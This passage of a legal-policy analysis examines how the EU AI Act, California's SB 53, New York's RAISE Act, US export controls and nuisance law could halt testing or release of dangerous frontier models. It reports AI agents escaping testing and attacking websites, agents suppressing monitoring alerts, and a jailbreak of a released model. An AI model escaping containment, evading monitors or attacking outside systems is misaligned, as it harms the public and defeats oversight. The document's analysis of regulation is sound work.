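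Even if Pistillo is right about internal use, the tests themselves might still be exempt, because Pistillo accepts that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act. That may depend on whether staff were already using the models when the tests went wrong. Developers often don't keep testing and internal use separate. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training. If the models that hacked outside organizations were already in regular use in the EU, the companies would find it much harder to rely on the exemption, and they couldn't rely on it at all for a model that was already on sale.

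The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out. The Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise when the agent starts attacking real organizations. The companies could reply that this exception covers only deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that they had tried to keep their agents inside. The companies' reading probably fits the text better, but it would put a company that accidentally lets a dangerous agent onto the internet in a stronger legal position than one that runs a planned and supervised trial there.

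Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. Once a company sells a model with systemic risk, the Commission can therefore ask whether the company dealt properly with the risk that the model would escape during testing. This is the Commission's best argument, and it doesn't require settling whether the Act governs the test itself. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

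This argument doesn't work for a model that the company never releases, unless its internal use counts as placing it on the market. Companies could also argue that obligations which begin "once" a model is on the market apply only to what happens after that point. But that reading would leave Article 55's reference to development with little to cover.

The Commission can intervene over an unreleased model only if the Act covers such models, which is the point in dispute. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that also depends on the Act covering them. If it does, the Commission could issue an emergency order to prevent a launch, provided it found a prima facie infringement. After an evaluation, it could also demand mitigation measures, which might include limits on internal use. Article 93 does not expressly let it stop a company from training a model.

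If the companies are right, a model in testing can't infringe the Act, so the Commission would have no basis for an emergency order until the company released the model or put it into service. The Commission could still use Article 91 to ask about the company's other models. But a recall after release would probably come too late for an open model.

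## Stops ordered or sought under other laws

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted under export control laws, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, and not under an AI law. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In November, California asked a court to order changes at OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance that are much older than frontier AI. Neither government had to show that a company had broken its own framework or that a model was above a compute threshold.

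### How the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

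Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that's right, withdrawing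 Fable 5 protected hardly anyone, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

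Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reports. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing center. But Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable 5 had before the order, as well as the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Because the administration hasn't published its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it had other evidence or thought even strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

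### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
- a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a license for an item, because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get it

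BIS exercises the power in the regulation by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the letters are private and often come before broader public restrictions. The June letter was new in that it applied to access to an AI model, and to every foreign national in the world.

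The biggest legal doubt is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when it restricted Fable 5, and BIS would have trouble reconciling them with the restriction. In January the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill may suggest that BIS lacks this authority now, but it isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to clarify a power that an agency already has.

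Commerce could answer that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would work. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the compiled version as an export of this kind. The possibility of distillation seems no stronger a reason to treat access to a model as one.

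Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. This would avoid the problem of access, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, not just particular kinds of answers. To defend that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

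The letter has other weaknesses. The military intelligence regulation covers specific countries, so it's a poor basis for barring a Canadian nurse or a British bank. The section on emerging technologies has its own process of interagency review and public notice. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process, in a letter reproduced in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler testified in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't necessarily need one. That might be a good answer for the military intelligence regulation, but not obviously for the section on emerging technologies.

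No court decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after access returned. Another company might also find it hard to challenge such an order, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. The company would mostly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, not just that it had judged the evidence badly.

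Even if the order was lawful, export controls don't give Commerce a general power to stop a release. They restrict access by foreign nationals, which here meant people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell them apart from foreign nationals. A developer that had already verified its users' identities could have kept selling the model in the United States, even to Americans who wanted to misuse it. Rozenshtein points out that a control that also covers employees, as this one did, might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

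### What changed before Commerce lifted the order

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. It came back before Fable 5, which had more safeguards. The approved organizations were defending critical infrastructure, and the shutdown had hurt them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the removal had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

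By then, Anthropic had made one technical change, training a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which Anthropic described as a drawback of the fix.

In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic said in its own announcement that it would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

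None of this gives the government a formal veto over Anthropic's next model, but Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. A sensible company in Anthropic's position would probably delay a release if government testers raised serious objections, even if no law required it to.

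Other developers could draw the same lesson. Ten days before the June 12 letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out a mandatory license. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at first, because the government asked it to. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignored the voluntary route, according to S&P Global. If companies join the system because they fear an export order, their participation isn't voluntary in the usual sense.

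### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case arose from the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 for developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint describes a two-and-a-half-day attack in which about 700 AI agents took about 17,600 hostile actions. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

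The state has two legal theories. The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tests. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight but learned of the hack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The second theory is public nuisance, which covers anything that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Bonta says OpenAI's conduct qualifies because it could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

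The state wants four things:

- an injunction against the practices it calls unlawful
- abatement of the nuisance, meaning that OpenAI would have to remove the danger
- any profits that OpenAI made from those practices
- a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls

The penalty could be trivial or fairly large, depending on how a court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents is one violation, or $44 million if each of the 17,600 hostile actions is. The larger figure is far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A court could also count the people who saw a misleading statement.

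The suit doesn't appear to rely on SB 53, since neither its caption nor its introduction mentions the act. This isn't too surprising, because the act allows injunctions only in whistleblower cases and its reporting rules apparently didn't cover the hack. Bonta can sue under both laws, though, and could still bring an SB 53 claim later.

One allegation in the complaint, that OpenAI never built the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to keep one's own promises. If a company tells the public that it follows a policy and doesn't, a court can treat the statement as a deceptive practice, even if the policy isn't the company's official framework under SB 53. This also matters for Anthropic, which calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Leaving a promise out of the compliance document may protect a company from an SB 53 penalty,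 but not from a deceptive-practice claim if it misleads the public about whether it keeps the promise.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the hack. Being singled out isn't much of a defense, since a practice can be dangerous even if every lab does it. Pointing to other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it could also encourage someone to sue those labs.

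Four nonprofit groups sued for an injunction shortly before the state filed its own case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups say the companies "must be stopped" and cite incidents such as agents getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders on the danger of their own products, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. Their case is harder than the attorney general's because a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property as a result of the practice, and a general risk of catastrophe doesn't meet that requirement.

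### Could a court stop testing or a release?

A California judge could probably stop some testing. The Unfair Competition Law lets courts issue any order needed to stop an unlawful practice. If Bonta proves that OpenAI runs dangerous agents without proper monitoring, the judge could forbid such tests until the monitoring is in place. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants an order requiring OpenAI to stop its risky activities.

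If the state proved only that OpenAI misled people, it would get much less. OpenAI could correct the deceptive statements and then test exactly as before. So the unfair-practices and nuisance claims matter most for anyone who wants the tests to become safer.

Nuisance law is flexible enough to cover a company's business decisions. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made former sellers of lead paint pay to remove it from homes, because they had promoted it despite knowing the danger. But children were already living with that paint, whereas OpenAI's next escape may never happen, so Bonta would have to convince a judge that the threat is serious enough to act on now. The 80 incidents would help his case, as would OpenAI's discovery, which Boone mentions, that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

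Blocking a release would be harder under this complaint, because the state mainly accuses OpenAI of careless testing. It accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it sells, but alleges that the company deliberately leaves them off during experiments. To stop a launch, Bonta would need evidence that the finished product was dangerous or that OpenAI was deceiving customers about it. Neither law rules out a case on those grounds, but this complaint does not quite make one.

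OpenAI might also argue that the legislature considered how to regulate frontier models and chose to require disclosure, so judges shouldn't add a ban of their own. California's Supreme Court addressed a similar argument in *Cel-Tech*, a 1999 case about a phone company's prices, and held that a business is safe from an unfair competition claim if another law clearly permits what it did, but not merely because the legislature failed to prohibit it. SB 53 neither permits nor forbids releasing or testing a dangerous model, so the argument would probably fail, although a judge might still hesitate to go much further than the legislature did.

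Time is a bigger obstacle, because a case like this can take years and frontier models change every few months. According to the complaint, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1, more than six weeks before the state sued. Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial, but the judge would have to decide technical questions quickly and with incomplete evidence.

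### No stated threshold

These older laws cover conduct that the frontier AI laws mostly do not. Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended act provides for an order to stop testing, and the European Commission's authority over models in testing is disputed. Commerce can also act much faster than the Commission, which normally has to hear from a company before ordering a recall under Article 93. Because the older laws don't define a frontier model, a developer can't avoid them by training a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

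A developer can't look up how much risk is too much. The export regulation refers to an "unacceptable risk", but this is the risk that foreign military intelligence obtains something, not the risk that people die, so it doesn't cover an American amateur with a nerve agent recipe. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would essentially halt all new releases, because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks.

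California's standards are no more precise than the ban in New York's original RAISE Act. Critics objected that the ban left courts to decide what was "unreasonable", but courts decide what is unfair or a nuisance in much the same way. The ban was also narrower, since it applied only to critical harm, defined by thresholds for deaths and damage. Removing the ban didn't free developers from vague standards, because New York, like California, still has general laws on deceptive practices and nuisance.

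California has the better procedure. OpenAI can see the accusations, answer them in public and appeal, and a judge has to explain any order, whereas Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening. If a model is about to help someone attack a power grid, the government shouldn't have to wait for a trial, but even an urgent order doesn't have to stay unexplained for 18 days. The federal government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. Some observers suspected a political motive. That suspicion may be unfair to the officials involved, but they could have answered it fairly easily by publishing a standard and applying it to everyone.

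### Proposals for a power to block a release

Anthropic complied with the June order, but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay a few days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if third-party assessment found that it presented unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. This would create a duty to halt that doesn't depend on the company's own judgment of the risk.

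Amodei went further in November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's voluntary delay. He outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training, a power the Commission doesn't clearly have under Article 93. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This wait would be a procedural condition rather than a duty to halt, because it would apply however safe the model seemed, but it would give evaluators time to find a reason for a longer stop.

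Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gets control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The worry has some basis. Anthropic has offered to contribute tests and best practices that the government can apply across the field, and a company that helps write the tests has an advantage in passing them. Embedded evaluators would also cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. On the other hand, the 60 to 90 days would mostly hold back the leading developer, which at the moment is often Anthropic.

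This objection is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's defense of the June order, which he presented as a reluctant last resort against a company that wouldn't fix its model. If the government sometimes needs to pull a model, companies and officials are better off with a written standard than without one. Having independent experts write the tests would be a better response to regulatory capture than leaving the decision to one cabinet secretary.

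Kessler gave the administration's more general objection when he told Congress that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He expected the government to develop further rules on releases, but cited the voluntary order as the current framework.

Members of Congress have proposed narrower powers. In July, after the Hugging Face hack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter questioning the June order, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. CyberScoop describes it as letting the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, order frontier labs to install controls that can throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Such controls would be useful because a company that has lost control of its own agents can't obey an order to stop. But requiring labs to install the controls is different from requiring their use, and the bill as described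 sets no level of risk at which labs must use them.

A commentary in CyberScoop argues that the problem won't be simple to fix. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects that a mandatory switch would be dangerous. The concern is serious if hospitals and power companies come to depend on a model, since anyone who got control of the switch could cut them all off at once. But it's a better reason to guard the switch carefully than to have none, because a developer that runs its own model can already turn it off, as Anthropic showed in June.

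The Remote Access Security Act would better support an order like the one in June, because it would settle that Commerce can control foreign access to technology over the internet. It wouldn't cover American users, and Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein describe it as addressing who may have access, not how dangerous a model is. Barmann, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic support a more comprehensive AI bill that Congress has not yet passed.

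### What federal preemption would change

Congress could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now if it overrides state AI laws and puts little in their place. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 can't do this alone, because a president can't repeal a state law. The order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Trump's advisers, including Sacks, to propose a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. A court can strike down a state law only if that law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and no federal statute yet regulates frontier models the way California and New York do.

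The case for a single national rule is stronger for blocking releases than for most of what the states have done, partly because the federal government has intelligence about foreign attackers that California doesn't. Giving up SB 53 might be worthwhile if Congress gave a federal agency clear power to stop dangerous releases, with published criteria and a right of appeal. It would not be worthwhile if Congress only enacted a federal version of the same disclosure rules.

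A federal statute that overrode only state laws written for AI developers would end the duty to comply with one's own framework, but Bonta's suit could probably continue, because the laws on unfair competition and nuisance apply to every business. Developers would then be left with the less predictable of the two kinds of state law. A broader statute might block suits like Bonta's as well. If it created no federal power to block deployment, Commerce's contested authority over exports would be the main way left for an American official to take a dangerous model offline. Under that authority, a developer that could verify its users' nationality would have to withdraw the model only from foreigners.

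## One dangerous model taken through each law

The example is an invented company in February 2027, a month after New York's amended law takes effect. It has $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, and has just trained a model with 3×10^26 operations at a computing cost of about $300 million. The company's tests show the model gives serious help toward a biological weapon, which puts it above the threshold in the company's framework. Outside testers have since gotten past the model's safeguards. The company still wants to release it in a week, from its own servers, to customers in Europe, California and New York.

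The company has signed the EU Code, and in its framework it promises to withhold any model above the threshold until the safeguards work. The model used three times the compute that defines a frontier model in the American laws and 30 times the European figure, so the company can't argue that it falls outside them. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people can get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so the company might argue that the model's help poses no catastrophic risk. In this example, though, the help goes well beyond what anyone could find in a library.

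### The European Union

Measure 4.2 of the Code forbids the release because the company's tests put the model over the limit the company set, and it has no working safeguard to bring the risk back down. The company could still argue that the risk is acceptable, for instance because nobody has shown that an amateur could finish the weapon. That argument would be weak before the AI Office, since the recitals in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, endorse the precautionary principle, particularly where the data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

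Stopping the launch in time is harder. The European Commission normally gives a company ten working days' notice before it restricts a model, and the launch is only five working days away, so the Commission would need its urgent procedure or its disputed emergency power. It would also have to learn of the problem before it receives the Model Report, which may arrive on launch day. If the Commission does learn of the problem in time and asks for the test results, the developer's refusal to answer would be an offence in itself, as Stan points out.

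The penalties for ignoring an emergency order also have a gap. The European Commission's page on fines lists four grounds, including failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but doesn't mention emergency orders, which come from the later regulation. If the company launched despite such an order, the Commission would probably have to fine it for the underlying breach of the Act.

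The company would be in breach of Article 55 of the Act for failing to mitigate a systemic risk. To fine it, the Commission must show that the breach was intentional or negligent. That should be easy, because the company read its own test results and deployed the model anyway. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, which here is $600 million. (The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million.)

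The fine might take years, because under its implementing regulation the European Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose it. Investigative steps such as a request for information restart the five-year period, up to a limit of 10 years in total, not counting time in court.

### California

SB 53 doesn't forbid the release, but the company's framework does, so launching would be illegal unless the company changes the framework first.

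The breach would also be hard to hide, because an honest transparency report on launch day would disclose it. If the company claimed to have complied, that misleading statement would be a second violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general might learn of the plan from an employee before launch. The act protects employees who work on these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no rule. If the company retaliates, the employee can ask a court for an injunction, but only against the retaliation.

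SB 53 does not authorize the attorney general to seek an injunction against the launch. The best alternative is probably the Unfair Competition Law. California courts read its ban on "unlawful" practices to include violations of other statutes, and a judge can enjoin a company that only proposes to engage in such a practice. The attorney general could argue that releasing the model in breach of the framework is unlawful, and ask for a temporary order within days. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim. The company would reply that the legislature chose a money penalty for this exact violation, but that reply is fairly weak because SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

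### New York, as amended

The result in New York is almost the same. The company has to hold the model back until the safeguards work or the company changes its promise. It must also have a disclosure statement on file, regardless of the biological test results.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets slightly higher penalties, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A missing disclosure statement costs $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, also lists a missing statement among the violations that the attorney general can penalize, so a developer may owe more than the daily charge.

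The attorney general would have to use an older law to stop the launch, as in California. New York's Executive Law lets her ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegal conduct in a business, and it treats conduct that affects more than one person as repeated. Selling a dangerous model to thousands of customers could well qualify, though she might have to wait until the sales begin.

### New York's original text

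Now suppose New York had never amended the RAISE Act. The company's training run cost more than $100 million, so the original act would cover both the model and the company, and a judge could decide whether the release was unreasonably risky.

The company would probably lose. It knows that the model helps with a biological weapon and that the safeguards don't work, and it has no better reason for launching now than the money. Its best defense would be that a terrorist attack isn't a "probable consequence" of the release.

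The attorney general could seek an injunction under the act itself, as well as a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, according to the New York State Senate's print of the original bill. Releasing the model without appropriate safeguards would violate a separate clause, so the total might reach $40 million, or about 17 and a half hours of the developer's revenue. The injunction would matter much more than the fine because it could keep the model off the market for as long as the danger lasted.

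### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that the framework promises only that a committee of executives will review the test results, and the committee approves the launch. In California, the company has kept its promise and can release the model. In New York, the framework might not be detailed enough, and the company could then owe a penalty, but the act still wouldn't forbid the release. The EU Code and the original New York ban would forbid it, since neither depends on a promise to withhold the model.

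Now suppose the company has promised to withhold such a model but deletes that promise a week before launch. Both states give it 30 days to publish the change, so the public might not see it until 23 days after the release. Neither act settles whether the change can take effect before it is published. If it can, the launch is legal.

In the EU, the AI Office might receive the new framework only on launch day. But the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter requires a framework to be at least state of the art after every update, and a company that drops a limit a week before breaching it would have trouble showing that its new framework is. The chapter also requires a signatory to reassess its framework when it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company isn't following it. The rewrite would leave the Commission with a dated record of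 what the company changed and why, which is useful evidence of intent. Under the original New York act, the rewrite would make no difference, because the risk would be just as unreasonable afterward.

A company that hasn't signed the Code isn't bound by Measure 4.2 but must still show that it complies with Article 55. If its model is dangerous and the safeguards are broken, it's hard to see how it could do that without withholding the model or restricting who can use it. The Commission could still order a recall, and the maximum fine would still be $600 million. Not signing would mainly give the company room to argue that it had mitigated the risk as far as was practical. Its position in the United States wouldn't change.

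Finally, suppose the company cancels the launch and gives the model only to its own researchers. Under both state laws, it hasn't deployed the model, so it hasn't broken any promise not to release it. It must still follow whatever its framework says about internal use. In the EU, it's disputed whether the Act and the Code cover a model the company will never sell. If the Code applies, Commitment 6 requires the company to protect the model against theft until it securely deletes the weights or makes them public, according to the Future of Life Institute's edition.

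The original New York act counted most internal use as deployment. But a few hundred vetted employees pose much less risk than the general public, so the attorney general would have to show that theft or a malicious employee made even this limited use unreasonably dangerous.

### The penalties against revenue

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it | Who can impose or seek it | Order to stop a release |
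|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover ($600 million) | 11 days | Commission | Yes, from the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 26 minutes | Attorney general | None in the act |
| New York, amended | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 26 minutes, then 79 minutes | Attorney general | None in the act |
| New York, missing disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Under 2 seconds | Department of Financial Services | None in the act |
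| New York, original | $10 million, then $30 million per later violation | 4.4 hours, then 13 hours | Attorney general | Yes, from a court |

One launch could involve several violations. Suppose the company breaks its framework, publishes a deficient transparency report and falsely claims to have complied. California could seek $3 million, and New York could seek $7 million if the second and third violations count as later ones. The total would be $10 million, or less than four and a half hours of the company's revenue.

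The total would grow if a court treated each day the model stayed on the market as a new violation. Neither state's penalty clause provides for this, and New York's legislature wrote a daily penalty only for the missing disclosure statement, which suggests it didn't intend one elsewhere. But even with fines of $1 million a day in California and $3 million a day in New York, the company would keep about 93% of its daily revenue.

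Total revenue is a slightly unfair comparison, because the company would still sell its older models if it held this one back. Its decision depends on the extra revenue from launching now. If the new model adds 10% to revenue, or about $5.5 million a day, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals a little over four hours of that extra revenue, which is still trivial. The EU's maximum equals about 110 days of it. A company that expects competitors to catch up within three months could therefore lose more to a full EU fine than it gained by launching early, even before subtracting the cost of running the model.

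The Commission may well fine less than the maximum, though, because it must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. An executive who puts the chance of the maximum fine at 20% would calculate an expected cost of $120 million, or about two days' revenue. The EU fine is a serious deterrent only if companies think the Commission will impose it.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied the penalty to the cost of the computing used to train the model. Gluck gives the maximum as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which for this model would be $30 million and $90 million. Such a penalty grows as models get more expensive to train, whereas SB 53's fixed $1 million matters less each year to a company whose revenue is rising.

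### Costs outside the frontier laws

The maximums above leave out liability under ordinary law, which is probably the company's largest financial risk in the United States. In its suit against OpenAI, California is also seeking restitution of improperly obtained money or property, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and 240,000 would match the EU's $600 million. A court might reach a large number of violations by counting misled customers, but judges have a lot of discretion over the final amount.

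Executives may also be sued personally. In June 2026, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, surrendered profits and an injunction, on grounds that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. A chief executive who isn't worried by a $1 million fine on the company might worry more about being sued personally over a biological weapon.

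If someone used the model in an attack, victims and their families could sue the company for negligence. With 1,000 deaths and $5 million in damages for each, the company would owe $5 billion, a quarter of its annual revenue. It would argue that the attacker was responsible, and New York's amended act expressly leaves that argument open. But the families would have the company's own transparency report, which shows that the company knew about the danger and the failed safeguards before launch. A disclosure duty can therefore make a release much more expensive without forbidding it. The deterrent is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

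Lawsuits also bring legal fees and take up executives' time. The damage to the company's reputation is harder to estimate but could easily exceed the fines. If customers who account for 2% of revenue left because of the affair, the company would lose $400 million a year, or 400 times California's maximum fine for one violation. But customers would have to hear about the risk and care about it, and a more capable model might attract more of them than the scandal drives away.

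### Outcomes and common mistakes

The table shows whether the law requires the company to hold the model back. Each row after the first changes one fact.

| Version of the case | EU | California | New York, amended | New York, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework promises to withhold the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Framework promises only a review | Yes | No | No, but the framework may be too vague | Very probably |
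| Company deletes the promise first | Yes, unless it can defend the new criteria | Probably not | Probably not | Very probably |
| Company hasn't signed the Code | Probably, under Article 55 | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Company uses the model only internally | Disputed | Only if the framework limits internal use | Only if the framework limits internal use | Only if internal use is itself unreasonably risky |

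People who read these laws, or summaries of them, often make the following mistakes:

- They treat a required report as a ban. Once the company has published a summary of its biological test results, it has met that duty and can go on selling.
- They take New York's filing rule for a safety license, although the state doesn't approve models.
- They assume that crossing a risk threshold stops a release. In California and New York, crossing it has only the consequences that the company's framework attaches to it.
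- They rely on summaries of the RAISE Act without checking the enacted text. Gluck's updated comparison, for instance, in one place gives $2 million as the maximum for later violations, but the figure is $3 million.
- They read a maximum per violation as if it grew with time. Fortune (2026) wrote that SB 53 penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of the breach. The act mentions only severity, so reaching millions takes more than one violation.
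- They confuse the EU Code, which is voluntary, with the AI Act, which also binds companies that never signed the Code.
- They conclude that nobody else can sue because only the attorney general can enforce the state acts. That limit covers penalties under those acts, and people harmed by a model can still sue under other laws.
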